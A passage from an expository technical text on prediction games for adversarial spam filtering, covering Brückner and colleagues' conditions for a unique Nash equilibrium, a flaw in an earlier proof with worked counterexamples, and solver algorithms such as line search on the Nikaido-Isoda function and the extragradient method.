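Given the assumptions for existence, Brückner and colleagues' theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium under three further conditions:

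1. The losses have equal second derivatives, $\ell''_L(z,y)=\ell''_G(z,y)$, at every decision value and for both labels.
2. The regularization parameters satisfy
$$\rho_L\rho_G > \tau^2\,\frac{c_L\cdot c_G}{\lambda_L\lambda_G}, \qquad \tau = \sup\,\tfrac12\bigl|\ell'_L(z,y)+\ell'_G(z,y)\bigr|,$$
where $c_L\cdot c_G=\sum_i c_{L,i}c_{G,i}$ and the supremum (the least upper bound) covers every decision value that the available moves allow and both labels.
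3. For every message, either $c_{L,i}=c_{G,i}$, or the gradient of the transformation cost with respect to that message doesn't depend on how the other messages change.

#### Equal curvature

Two functions with the same second derivative differ only by a linear function. The first condition therefore means that, for each label, the data generator's loss equals the learner's loss plus a linear function of the decision value. In NLR, this linear function is $z$ for spam, because $\log(1+e^{z}) - \log(1+e^{-z}) = z$, and zero for legitimate mail.

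Brückner and colleagues call this a crucial restriction. It is the hardest of the three to justify, because the learner can choose its own loss but not the spammer's. Suppose spammers are more sensitive to the decision boundary than the logistic loss implies, and $\tfrac12\log(1+e^{2z})$ describes their loss better. This loss is also smooth and convex, but its second derivative is larger than the learner's near the boundary and smaller far from it, so the theorem doesn't apply.

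The proof fails when the curvatures differ. Let $p$ and $q$ be the learner's and the data generator's curvature terms for one message, after weighting, and write $\alpha = u^\top\dot{x}_i$ and $\beta = w^\top v_i$. The message then contributes $(\alpha+\beta)(p\alpha+q\beta)$ to the curvature part. If $p=q$, this equals $p(\alpha+\beta)^2$, which is never negative because $p$ is positive. Otherwise it is negative for some $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Strong regularization may still outweigh the negative contribution, so unequal curvature doesn't imply several equilibria. A constant ratio between the curvatures isn't a problem either, because multiplying one player's entire cost by a positive number can make the curvatures equal without changing that player's preferences.

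Brückner and colleagues suggest that an easy way to meet the condition is to give one player a loss that depends only on $yz$ and the other player the same loss with the sign of $z$ reversed. This works only if the loss has the same curvature at $z$ and $-z$, which is true of the logistic loss but not of the exponential loss $e^{-yz}$ used in some boosting methods. With the exponential loss, the two players' second derivatives on spam would be $e^{-z}$ and $e^{z}$.

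Antagonistic losses, where $\ell_G=-\ell_L$, have opposite second derivatives, which are equal only if both are zero. They therefore meet the condition only if they are linear. Their slopes then cancel as well, so $\tau=0$ and any positive regularization is enough.

Games with curved antagonistic losses may still have a unique equilibrium. Such a game becomes zero-sum if we subtract from each player's cost the other player's penalty, which the first player can't influence. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) gives a uniqueness condition for such games that involves only the curvature of each player's cost in its own move. The paper contrasts this with Rosen's condition, which it describes as also restricting the cross derivatives (how one player's slope responds to the other's move). But with equal weights, the cross derivatives in these games cancel in $J+J^\top$, so Rosen's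 condition also involves only own curvature here.

For example, suppose the learner has the logistic loss and the data generator has its negative, with equal cost factors. The 2012 theorem doesn't cover this game. The data generator's loss curves downward, by at most $\lVert w\rVert^2/4$ per message (leaving out the common factor $1/n$), and the transformation cost has to outweigh this. Since the learner's best response never has $\lVert w\rVert^2$ above $1.386/\rho_L$, the equilibrium is unique if $\rho_L\rho_G$ is greater than about 0.35.

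#### Enough regularization

The second condition sets a lower bound on the product of the two regularization parameters, so a larger value of one can make up for a smaller value of the other. If spammers can easily rewrite their messages ($\rho_G$ is small), the learner has to penalize large weights more heavily. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive because a weakly regularized filter will perform poorly anyway when old mail predicts future mail poorly. The learner chooses $\rho_L$, but $\rho_G$ is supposed to describe how much spammers mind changing their messages. A learner who overestimates $\rho_G$ may believe that the equilibrium is unique when the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

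The number $\lambda_G$ depends on the direction in which change is penalized least. The squared distance penalizes change equally in all directions. If changes to the greeting were instead penalized a tenth as much as changes to any other feature, $\lambda_G$ would be a tenth of its previous value and the required product would be ten times larger, even though the penalties on the other features had not changed.

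The factor $c_L\cdot c_G$ measures how much the two players' weights overlap across messages. With 400 messages and equal cost factors, it is $1/400$. If both players put half their weight on the same message and spread the rest evenly, it is about $1/4$, and the required product of regularization parameters is about 100 times larger than with equal factors. If the learner puts 90% of its weight on 200 legitimate messages and the data generator puts 90% of its weight on 200 spam messages, with an even spread within each group, the required product is 0.36 times its value with equal factors.

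#### Cost factors or linked messages

The third condition is mainly technical. The squared distance satisfies it whatever the cost factors are, because it is a sum of separate costs, one per message. If the transformation cost links messages, for example because a spammer can save money by making the same change to a whole batch, the theorem requires both players to have the same cost factors.

Unequal cost factors lead to unequal weights $r_i$, and multiplying the rows of a matrix by different numbers can destroy positive semidefiniteness. For example, the $2\times 2$ matrix of ones is positive semidefinite. After multiplying its second row by 9, the symmetric part has 1 and 9 on the diagonal and 5 elsewhere. Its determinant is $9-25=-16$, so it is no longer positive semidefinite. With separate transformation costs, the matrix has no entries linking different messages, so this can't happen.

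### Nash logistic regression

In NLR, the learner's loss $\log(1+e^{-yz})$ and the data generator's loss $\log(1+e^{z})$ both have the second derivative

$$\ell''(z) = \frac{1}{(1+e^{z})(1+e^{-z})}$$

for either label, so the curvatures are equal. The learner's penalty $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ gives $\lambda_L=1$. The transformation cost is an average over $n$ messages, which gives $\lambda_G=1/n$.

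That leaves $\tau$, which depends on the sum of the two players' slopes:

| Decision value $z$ | Learner's slope on spam | Data generator's slope | Sum on spam | Sum on legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.88 | 0.12 | −0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.76 |

On spam the slopes have opposite signs, and their sum always lies between −1 and 1. On legitimate mail the slopes are equal and add up to something between 0 and 2. Half of the largest possible sum is 1, and the players never quite reach it because decision values are finite, so $\tau<1$. Brückner and colleagues conclude that NLR has a unique equilibrium if

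$$\rho_L\rho_G \ge n\,(c_L\cdot c_G).$$

With equal cost factors, $c_L\cdot c_G=1/n$ and the condition becomes $\rho_L\rho_G\ge 1$, which doesn't depend on the number of messages or features. For example, a learner who believes that $\rho_G=4$ needs $\rho_L\ge 0.25$.

### The Nash support vector machine

One drawback of NLR is that every training message affects the filter. At an equilibrium where the limits on the moves play no role, the learner's weights satisfy

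$$w = -\frac{1}{\rho_L}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,\ell'_{L,i}\,\dot{x}_i,$$

and the slope of the logistic loss is never exactly zero. In a support vector machine, messages that the filter classifies correctly by a wide enough margin drop out of this sum.

The hinge loss itself won't work here. Besides lacking a second derivative at its corner, it bends in the wrong place. On spam, the learner's loss would bend at $z=1$ and the data generator's at $z=-1$, so smoothing the corners slightly would still leave the curvatures unequal. Brückner and colleagues instead start from the perceptron loss, $\max(0,-yz)$, whose corner is at zero, and round it off with a piece of a cosine. The resulting trigonometric loss is

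$$\ell^t(z,y)=\begin{cases} -yz & \text{if } yz<-s,\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-yz}{2}-\dfrac{s}{\pi}\cos\!\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2s}\,yz\right) & \text{if } |yz|\le s,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } yz>s, \end{cases}$$

where $s>0$ sets the width of the rounded section. With $s=1$, a message exactly on the decision boundary has a loss of 0.18, and a correctly classified message has no loss once its decision value is at least 1 in size. The second derivative is $\frac{\pi}{4s}\cos\left(\frac{\pi z}{2s}\right)$ within the rounded section and zero outside it. It is continuous, and it is the same for both labels.

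The NSVM is the prediction game in which the learner has loss $\ell^t(z,y)$ and the data generator has loss $\ell^t(z,-1)$, again with squared penalties. A correctly classified message with $|z|>s$ has no direct effect on the learner's weights. If a legitimate message has $z<-s$, its sender also has no reason to change it, whereas in NLR senders change every message at least slightly.

The sums of the slopes cover the same ranges as in NLR, with one small difference. The trigonometric loss has a slope of exactly 1 in size beyond the rounded section, so the players can reach the extreme sums and $\tau$ can equal 1. The condition for a unique equilibrium therefore needs a strict inequality:

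$$\rho_L\rho_G > n\,(c_L\cdot c_G),$$

or $\rho_L\rho_G>1$ with equal cost factors. The width $s$ doesn't appear. Making the rounded section narrower increases the curvature near zero, but curvature that both players share does no harm in the proof.

### Why legitimate mail makes the condition stricter

The slopes can add up to nearly 2 only on legitimate mail. If all the mail is spam, the sum never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so $\tau\le\tfrac12$. The required product then falls by a factor of four, to $\rho_L\rho_G\ge\tfrac14$ for NLR with equal cost factors and $\rho_L\rho_G>\tfrac14$ for the NSVM. The theorem defines $\tau$ over both labels, but the proof uses only the labels that occur in the training sample, so the lower value is valid. The one-message game contains only spam, so its product of 1, which just meets the general condition, is four times the spam-only threshold.

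For mixed mail, the sum in the slope part gives something between the two. If a share $p$ of the messages is spam and all cost factors are equal, each spam message contributes at most 1 to the sum of squared slopes and each legitimate message at most 4. NLR then has a unique equilibrium if

$$\rho_L\rho_G \ge 1-\tfrac34\,p.$$

Brückner and colleagues train many of their filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, for which a product of 0.625 is enough. If only spam can change, as in Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 experiments, the sum excludes the legitimate messages and the requirement falls to $p/4$, or 0.125 for the same sample.

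Honest senders make uniqueness harder to guarantee because they want the same thing as the learner. In the newsletter example, both sides wanted the newsletters to arrive, and this gave them two ways to agree.

Rosen's approach also applies to other games. Rota Bulò and colleagues later used it for players who randomize their moves. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, extended Rosen's property to obtain another sufficient condition for uniqueness in some concave games. None of these conditions is necessary, so a prediction game that fails them may still have only one equilibrium.

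## How several equilibria arise

The 2012 theorem requires equal curvature and a minimum amount of regularization. The theorem it replaced required neither. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer stated that a prediction game has exactly one equilibrium whenever four conditions hold:

1. Both losses are convex and twice differentiable in the decision value.
2. For each label, one player's loss rises with the decision value while the other's falls.
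3. Both regularizers are strictly convex.
4. Each player's set of moves is non-empty, compact and convex.

The second condition expresses the conflict between the players. On spam, a higher score is good for the learner and bad for the sender. If the theorem were true, any positive amount of regularization would guarantee a single equilibrium, and a provider could rely on that without having to guess how much spammers mind rewriting their messages.

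### The flaw in the proof

Kanzow found the flaw in 2010, according to a preprint that Brückner and colleagues released the following year. Like the later proof, the 2009 proof uses Rosen's condition, so it has to show that the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite. It tries to do this with eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of a matrix $M$ is a number $\lambda$ such that $Md=\lambda d$ for some non-zero vector $d$. A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when all its eigenvalues are positive. But the pseudo-Jacobian usually isn't symmetric, and for other matrices positive eigenvalues prove much less. Take

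$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A+B=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only eigenvalue of $A$ is 1, yet $d^\top A d=-2$ for $d=(1,-1)$, so a matrix with positive eigenvalues need not be positive definite. The only eigenvalue of $B$ is also 1, but $A+B$ has the eigenvalues 6 and −2, so a sum of matrices with positive eigenvalues can have a negative one. The 2009 proof needed both inferences to hold, because it split the pseudo-Jacobian into parts and concluded from their eigenvalues that the whole was positive definite.

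Brückner and colleagues explain that the step about sums would hold if the two matrices had a common Lyapunov solution, meaning a single symmetric positive definite matrix $P$ for which $PA+A^\top P$ and $PB+B^\top P$ are both positive definite. The eigenvalues of $A+B$ would then have positive real parts, but $A+B$ might still not be positive definite.

The eigenvalues of a $2\times2$ matrix depend on the two off-diagonal entries only through their product, while $d^\top M d$ depends on them only through their sum. In the part of the pseudo-Jacobian that contains the slopes of the losses, these entries are the two players' slopes, up to positive weights. If the losses move in opposite directions, the product of the slopes is never positive, which is enough to control the eigenvalues but does not keep the sum small. On spam that the filter blocks with a high score, the learner's logistic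 slope is close to 0 and the sender's is close to 1, so the product is close to 0 but the sum is close to 1. The 2012 theorem limits the sum, which is why it needs a minimum amount of regularization.

The curvature part has the same problem. The 2009 proof multiplies the learner's rows by a number $r$ and the data generator's rows by $1-r$. With logistic losses, the curvature part is positive semidefinite at every pair of moves only if $r=\tfrac12$. But the proof uses the value of $r$ that suits the slopes, which is often close to 0 or 1.

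The proof also has a smaller gap. It assumes that a strictly convex regularizer always has a positive second derivative, but $w^4$ is strictly convex and its second derivative is zero at $w=0$. The 2012 version closes this gap by requiring strong convexity.

A game with a single message is a counterexample to the 2009 theorem. The faults in the theorem's proof do not by themselves show that it is false, and Brückner and colleagues describe the earlier claims only as "unproven".

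### A spam message with three equilibria

The counterexample below is a new calculation and doesn't come from the papers. Take the one-message game again, with logistic losses and squared penalties, but let the old spam message have $x=10$ and weaken the regularization to $\rho_L=0.05$ and $\rho_G=0.2$. Both moves can range over any interval large enough to contain the values below, say from −100 to 100. All four of the 2009 conditions then hold. The first-order conditions are

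$$0.05\,w=\frac{\dot{x}}{1+e^{w\dot{x}}},\qquad 0.2\,(10-\dot{x})=\frac{w}{1+e^{-w\dot{x}}}.$$

Three pairs of moves solve both equations:

| Equilibrium | $w$ | $\dot{x}$ | Each side of the learner's equation | Each side of the sender's equation | Learner's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy weight | 2.355 | 0.587 | 0.118 | 1.883 | 0.363 | 10.47 |
| Middle weight | 1.788 | 1.571 | 0.089 | 1.686 | 0.138 | 9.97 |
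| Light weight | 0.848 | 5.792 | 0.042 | 0.842 | 0.025 | 6.69 |

The light-weight row satisfies both equations up to rounding. It has $w\dot{x}\approx4.91$, and $e^{4.91}\approx136$. In the learner's equation, the left side is $0.05\times0.848\approx0.042$ and the right side is $5.792/137\approx0.042$. In the sender's equation, the left side is $0.2\times4.208\approx0.842$ and the right side is $0.848\times136/137\approx0.842$.

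Each cost is strictly convex in the player's own move, as in the earlier one-message game, so all three pairs are equilibria. The 2009 theorem is therefore false. The 2012 theorem doesn't apply because $\rho_L\rho_G=0.01$, far below even the lower threshold of $\tfrac14$ for a sample that contains only spam.

The players' expectations about each other keep each equilibrium in place. If the learner expects the message to still use "refinance" often, a small weight is enough to give the message a high score, and a larger weight would mostly add to the learner's penalty. A small weight also gives the sender little reason to cut the word. But if the learner expects the sender to remove nearly every use of the word, it needs a large weight to get a high score from what remains, and a large weight gives the sender a reason to remove nearly every use.

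Both players do worst in the heavy-weight equilibrium and best in the light-weight one. In the heavy-weight equilibrium, changing the message accounts for 8.86 of the sender's cost of 10.47, yet the filter still blocks the message, as it does in all three equilibria.

It might seem that two rational players would simply pick the equilibrium they both prefer. The next table shows why this is risky. Each cell gives the learner's cost and then the sender's:

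| | Sender expects the heavy weight, $\dot{x}=0.587$ | Sender expects the light weight, $\dot{x}=5.792$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays $w=2.355$ | 0.363, 10.47 | 0.139, 15.41 |
| Learner plays $w=0.848$ | 0.493, 9.83 | 0.025, 6.69 |

If the learner plays the light weight and the sender has stripped the message, the learner's loss is 0.493, which is higher than in any of the three equilibria. If the sender leaves most of the message alone and the filter turns out to be heavy, the sender's loss is 15.41. Each player's move in the worse equilibrium is safer, so a player who doubts the other has a reason to choose it. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt.

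An obvious starting point is the weight chosen by a learner who ignores the sender, $w\approx0.583$. If the players then work out their best replies in turn, the weight rises to 0.848, which is the better outcome. Starting from any weight between 1.79 and 2.35, the same process leads to the heavy-weight equilibrium.

The number of equilibria also depends on the old message. With the same regularization parameters, there are three only if $x$ is between about 9.2 and 10.5. Outside this range there is only one. In that equilibrium, the sender removes most of the feature if $x$ is below the range and keeps more than half of it if $x$ is above. So a modest difference between two training samples can lead to very different equilibrium filters.

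Limits on the sender's moves can also remove equilibria. In Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 experiments, $\dot{x}$ can't fall below 5, which leaves only the light-weight equilibrium. But the theorem is still false, because it covered any compact and convex set of moves.

Brückner draws a similar situation in his thesis, where two best-reply curves cross three times. Both players do worse at one of the crossings than at another. The spam example shows that this can also happen in a prediction game with ordinary losses and penalties.

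### A legitimate message with three equilibria

An honest sender and the learner both want the filter to deliver the message, but they can still fail to coordinate. Suppose that the single feature is the length of the message compared with the average, so that it can be negative. The old message is legitimate and of average length, so $x=0$. In NLR, both players then have the loss $\log(1+e^{w\dot{x}})$. Write $s=1/(1+e^{-w\dot{x}})$ for the slope of this loss. The first-order conditions are

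$$\rho_L w=-s\,\dot{x},\qquad \rho_G\,\dot{x}=-s\,w.$$

Multiplying the learner's condition by $\rho_G$ and substituting the sender's gives $\rho_L\rho_G\,w=s^2w$. One solution is $w=0$, which also makes $\dot{x}=0$. The filter ignores length and the sender leaves the message alone. At any other solution, $s=\sqrt{\rho_L\rho_G}$. The conditions also give $w$ and $\dot{x}$ opposite signs, so $w\dot{x}$ is negative and $s$ is less than $\tfrac12$. Extra equilibria therefore exist only if

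$$\rho_L\rho_G<\tfrac14,$$

and whenever this holds there are exactly two of them.

With $\rho_L=\rho_G=0.25$, the slope at the extra equilibria is $s=\tfrac14$, so $w\dot{x}=-\log 3\approx-1.099$, and the first-order conditions reduce to $w=-\dot{x}$. The three equilibria are $(0,0)$, $(1.048,-1.048)$ and $(-1.048,1.048)$. In the second, the filter treats long messages as suspicious and the sender writes a short one. In the third, the filter treats short messages as suspicious and the sender writes a long one.

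Each player's cost is 0.693 at $(0,0)$ and 0.425 at either of the others. The players have exactly the same preferences, and they would both gain by agreeing on short or long. But they can't communicate, and nothing in the game favours one over the other. If the learner penalizes length and the sender writes a long message, the decision value is $+1.099$. The filter blocks a message that both of them wanted delivered, and each pays

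$$\log 4+0.125\times1.099\approx1.524.$$

This is more than three times the cost at either of the better equilibria and more than twice the cost of ignoring length altogether.

The equilibrium at $(0,0)$ is unstable. If the learner expects the sender to deviate slightly from average length, its best reply is a weight about twice as large as that deviation, with the opposite sign. The sender's best reply to that weight is about twice as large again. Because the players share a loss, each is in effect minimizing the same function, the shared loss plus both penalties. This function has a saddle point at $(0,0)$ with a valley on either side. From there, neither player can reduce the function by moving alone, but they can by moving together.

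This second example is consistent with the 2009 theorem, which applies only when the losses move in opposite directions for each label. The example belongs to NLR as Brückner and colleagues defined it in 2012. With equal cost factors, their general condition for a unique equilibrium is $\rho_L\rho_G\ge1$, but in this game a product of $\tfrac14$ is enough. The general condition is stricter because the proof covers every pair of moves, including those where the two slopes add up to nearly 2. At the equilibria of this game, the decision value is never positive and the slopes add up to at most 1.

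### Repeated runs on real email

Games with hundreds of messages are too large to solve by hand, so Brückner and colleagues looked for extra equilibria by experiment. They drew 400 emails at random and ran one solver from a random starting point until it converged. They then ran a second solver on the same emails from a different random starting point, and after each iteration measured the distance between its weight vector and the first solver's answer. They did this 10 times for each setting of the regularization parameters.

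Their plot covers NLR on mail from an email provider, with $\rho_G$ set to 1, 4, 16 and 64. For each of these values they tried six values of $\rho_L$, with equal cost factors throughout:

| $\rho_L\rho_G$ in the plot legend | Relation to the bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | holds with room to spare | all runs agreed |
| 1 | holds exactly | all runs agreed |
| 1/2 | broken by a factor of 2 | all runs agreed |
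| 1/4 | broken by a factor of 4 | all runs agreed |
| 1/16 | broken by a factor of 16 | see below |
| 1/64 | broken by a factor of 64 | see below |

Where the runs agreed, the remaining distances were about as small as numerical accuracy allowed. For the two weakest settings, Brückner and colleagues report that some runs failed to converge or started to converge to different equilibria. Their text describes these settings as violations by factors of 8 and 16, but the legend gives 16 and 64. The 2011 preprint, the 2012 article and the thesis all contain this mismatch. The results therefore show that the runs agreed down to a product of $\tfrac14$ and stopped agreeing somewhere below it, but not whether they still agreed at $\tfrac18$.

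Spam in the sample lowers the requirement to $1-\tfrac34p$, where $p$ is the share of spam. According to Brückner's thesis, spam makes up between 65% and 77% of the email collections, so the requirement is between 0.42 and 0.51. A product of $\tfrac12$ may well have satisfied it, which makes the agreement at $\tfrac12$ less surprising. The runs at $\tfrac14$ are more informative because no version of the bound covers them.

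Brückner and colleagues conclude from the agreement only that the equilibrium was either still unique or that a second one was unlikely to be found. Ten comparisons can't rule out a second equilibrium that few starting points lead to. If 5% of starting points led to it, whichever solver was used, two runs would disagree about 9.5% of the time, and all ten comparisons would still agree about 37% of the time. Agreement across all four values of $\rho_G$ makes a missed equilibrium less likely, but each value defines a different game, and one could have a second equilibrium when the others don't.

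### What it means to break the bound

Brückner's thesis calls the bounds for NLR and the NSVM "necessary conditions" for a unique equilibrium, but they are sufficient rather than necessary. The 2012 article correctly states that a unique equilibrium necessarily exists when the bounds hold, though one can also exist when they don't.

In the small games, the equilibrium can be unique even when the product $\rho_L\rho_G$ is well below 1. For the legitimate message with $\rho_L=\rho_G=0.6$, the product is 0.36 and $(0,0)$ is the only equilibrium. For the spam message with $x=2$ instead of 10, there is only one equilibrium even with $\rho_L=0.05$ and $\rho_G=0.2$. The sender cuts the feature to about 0.08 and the learner chooses a weight of about 0.75.

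A provider whose parameters break the bound therefore has no guarantee that the equilibrium is unique, but it may still be. The provider can look for several equilibria by running a solver from different starting points. If two runs end at different pairs of moves, and each pair satisfies both players' first-order conditions, the game has more than one equilibrium.

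## Algorithms for finding the equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues compared two solvers in their tests for multiple equilibria. One repeatedly lowers a number that measures how far a pair of moves is from equilibrium. The other follows both players' gradients, with a correction that keeps the players from circling.

### The Nikaido-Isoda function

The first algorithm relies on a function that Nikaido and Isoda introduced in 1955. Treat each message as having its own sender, as in the uniqueness proof. For current moves $(w,\dot{x})$ and alternative moves $(w',\dot{x}')$, the weighted Nikaido-Isoda function is

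$$\vartheta(w,\dot{x},w',\dot{x}') = r_0\bigl(\theta_L(w,\dot{x})-\theta_L(w',\dot{x})\bigr)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\bigl(\theta_G(w,\dot{x})-\theta_G(w,\dot{x}^{(i)})\bigr),$$

where $\dot{x}^{(i)}$ is $\dot{x}$ with only the $i$-th message replaced by its alternative. Each term is what one player saves by switching while everyone else stays put. Let $V(w,\dot{x})$ be the largest value of this sum over all alternative moves.

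$V$ is never negative, because every player can keep its current move and save nothing. It is zero at an equilibrium, where no player can save anything, and positive everywhere else, because at least one player can save something and the weights are positive. Finding an equilibrium therefore means reducing $V$ to zero.

Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025), in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, warn that $V$ isn't the amount by which total costs would fall if all players switched at once. In the one-message game with $x=2$ and $\rho_L=\rho_G=1$, the filter that ignores the sender, $w=0.521$, is the learner's best reply to the unchanged message. The sender can lower its cost by 0.070 by cutting the feature to 1.635, so $V=0.070$ at this pair of strategies. But that cut raises the learner's cost by 0.053, so total costs fall by only 0.017.

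### Inexact line search

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose any starting weights $w$, and start the data at the old mail, $\dot{x}=x$.
2. Compute each player's best reply to the other's current move. For the learner, this is ordinary training on the current version of the transformed mail.
3. Take the direction $d$ that leads from the current moves to the best replies.
4. Try going the whole way, then a fraction 0.2 of the way, then 0.04, and so on. Accept the first fraction $t$ for which $V$ falls by at least $0.001\,t\lVert d\rVert^2$.
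5. Move both players by that fraction and return to step 2. Stop when the squared distance moved is at most $10^{-14}$.

The search is inexact because it accepts the first fraction that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Each fraction it tries still requires a new value of $V$, and so a new pair of best replies.

In the one-message game, every full step passes the test, so the search follows the same rounds of best replies as before:

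| Current $w$ | Current $\dot{x}$ | Best replies | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5213 | 2.0000 | 0.5213, 1.6346 | 0.0705 |
| 0.5213 | 1.6346 | 0.5005, 1.6346 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5005 | 1.6346 | 0.5005, 1.6518 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5005 | 1.6518 | 0.5019, 1.6518 | 0.000002 |

Full steps can also move away from the equilibrium. Suppose there is one spam message with linear losses, $-w\dot{x}$ for the learner and $w\dot{x}$ for the sender, and that $x=0$ and $\rho_L=\rho_G=0.1$. Linear antagonistic losses satisfy the 2012 theorem with any positive regularization, so the equilibrium at $w=\dot{x}=0$ is unique. But the best replies are $w=10\dot{x}$ and $\dot{x}=-10w$, so a full step from $(1,0)$ leads to $(0,-10)$, ten times as far from the equilibrium. The line search rejects the fractions 1, 0.2 and 0.04, and accepts 0.008. Each iteration then lowers $V$ by about 1%, so the method converges slowly.

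The theorem's conditions guarantee that some fraction will work, because the direction towards the best replies lowers $V$ whenever the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite. With weaker regularization there may be no such fraction. In the earlier game with a legitimate message of average length and $\rho_L=\rho_G=0.25$, the best replies to $(0.1,-0.1)$ are $(0.198,-0.198)$, and every step towards them increases $V$. The search gets stuck there, although the game has three equilibria. Some of the runs on real email that failed to converge may have got stuck in the same way. Brückner and colleagues abandon a run after about 30 reductions of the step.

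### The equilibrium as a variational inequality

The second algorithm avoids computing best replies. Write $z=(w,\dot{x})$ for both players' moves together and $g$ for the pseudo-gradient, with the weights from the uniqueness proof. Then $z^*$ is an equilibrium exactly when

$$g(z^*)^\top(z-z^*)\ge 0 \quad\text{for every available } z.$$

This is a variational inequality. If the limits on the moves don't constrain either player at $z^*$, it reduces to $g(z^*)=0$. A player at a limit may have a non-zero slope, as long as it could lower its cost only by breaking the limit. For example, suppose the sender in the one-message game can't reduce the feature below 1.8. The equilibrium is then $w\approx0.512$ and $\dot{x}=1.8$, where the sender's slope is 0.166, so it could lower its cost only by reducing the feature further.

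The obvious method is for both players to take small steps against their own gradients at the same time. This can fail, for example in the game with linear losses when the penalties are removed. The learner then wants $w$ to have the same sign as $\dot{x}$, while the sender wants $\dot{x}$ to have the opposite sign to $w$. If the steps were infinitely small, the point $(w, \dot{x})$ would circle the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ forever, but each step of size $\eta$ multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so it spirals outwards.

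The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, uses two gradients per iteration:

1. Take a trial step, $\bar{z}=z-\eta\,g(z)$.
2. Compute the gradient at the trial point, $g(\bar{z})$.
3. Go back to $z$ and take the real step with that gradient, $z-\eta\,g(\bar{z})$.

After either step, if the result lies outside the available moves, the method projects it to the nearest available point. With $\eta=0.5$, the first trial step from $(1,0)$ leads to $(1,-0.5)$. The gradient there is $(0.5,1)$, and the real step leads to $(0.75,-0.5)$, which is closer to the equilibrium:

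| Iteration | Plain steps | Distance | Extragradient | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 1.12 | (0.75, −0.5) | 0.90 |
| 2 | (0.75, −1) | 1.25 | (0.31, −0.75) | 0.81 |
| 3 | (0.25, −1.38) | 1.40 | (−0.14, −0.72) | 0.73 |
| 4 | (−0.44, −1.5) | 1.56 | (−0.46, −0.47) | 0.66 |

Penalties pull both players towards the equilibrium, so plain steps can then converge if they are short enough. With $\rho_L=\rho_G=0.1$, this requires $\eta$ below 0.198. Even with the best step size, plain steps take about 140 iterations to halve the distance to the equilibrium, while the extragradient method with $\eta=0.5$ takes four.

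Brückner and colleagues use a modified version that chooses its own step sizes. It takes a projected gradient step to get a direction $d$, then shortens the step until $g(\bar{z})^\top d$ is clearly negative at the trial point $\bar{z}=z+td$. Under the theorem's conditions, the equilibrium satisfies $g(\bar{z})^\top(z^*-\bar{z})\le0$, while the current point has $g(\bar{z})^\top(z-\bar{z})>0$. The plane through $\bar{z}$ perpendicular to $g(\bar{z})$ therefore separates the two points or passes through the equilibrium. The algorithm then moves from $z$ to the nearest point on that plane, which always brings it closer to the equilibrium. In the game without penalties, it goes from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,-0.5)$ in one iteration.

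### Antagonistic losses and the joint cost

Brückner and Scheffer had proposed a different algorithm in 2009 for games with antagonistic losses. Write $P_L(w)$ and $P_G(\dot{x})$ for the two penalties, including their regularization parameters, and define the joint cost

$$\theta_0(w,\dot{x})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_L(w^\top\dot{x}_i,y_i)+P_L(w)-P_G(\dot{x}).$$

The learner's cost is $\theta_0+P_G(\dot{x})$. The learner can't influence $P_G(\dot{x})$, so its best reply is to minimize $\theta_0$. The data generator's cost is $-\theta_0+P_L(w)$, and it can't influence $P_L(w)$, so its best reply is to maximize $\theta_0$. If the game has a unique equilibrium, the learner can therefore find its equilibrium strategy by solving $\min_w\max_{\dot{x}}\theta_0$.

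This resembles minimizing the learner's own worst case, $\min_w\max_{\dot{x}}\theta_L$, except that the worst-case problem leaves out $P_G$, so the opponent can change the data without penalty. In the one-message game with a logistic loss for the learner and its negative for the sender, the joint cost gives $w\approx0.515$ and $\dot{x}\approx1.857$. With no limits on the message, the learner's own worst case gives $w=0$, as in the earlier minimax example.

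To solve the joint problem, the 2009 algorithm finds the data that maximize $\theta_0$ for the current weights, then takes a gradient step in $w$ as if those data were fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this gradient when the maximizing data are unique. But the algorithm as printed also holds the data fixed when it tests the length of the step, and this can be a serious mistake. In the game with linear losses and $\rho_L=\rho_G=0.1$, the most damaging message is $\dot{x}=-10w$ and the gradient is $10.1w$. A full step passes the test and takes the learner from $w$ to $-9.1w$, further from the equilibrium at zero. Recomputing the data for each step size would fix this. The test would then reject 1, ½ and ¼, and accept ⅛, which leads to $-0.26w$. (This failure and its repair are new calculations and don't come from the paper.)

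Solving the joint problem also doesn't prove that an equilibrium exists. Suppose the learner's loss on a spam message is $(1-w\dot{x})^2$, with $x=2$, $\dot{x}$ between 1 and 3, and $\rho_L=\rho_G=0.1$. The minimax weight is 0.5. The sender's best replies to it are 1 and 3, but the learner's best replies to those are about 0.95 and 0.33, and the game has no equilibrium. A provider can check whether a solution is an equilibrium by computing both players' best replies to it.

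### Kernels and real messages

A linear classifier can't capture some patterns, such as a word that is suspicious only alongside another. Kernel methods can capture such patterns by mapping each message $x$ to a richer feature vector $\varphi(x)$. They don't need to compute $\varphi(x)$ explicitly, because a kernel function $k(x,x')$ gives the inner product of $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(x')$.

Brückner and colleagues describe two ways to use kernels. In the first, both players work with combinations of the training messages:

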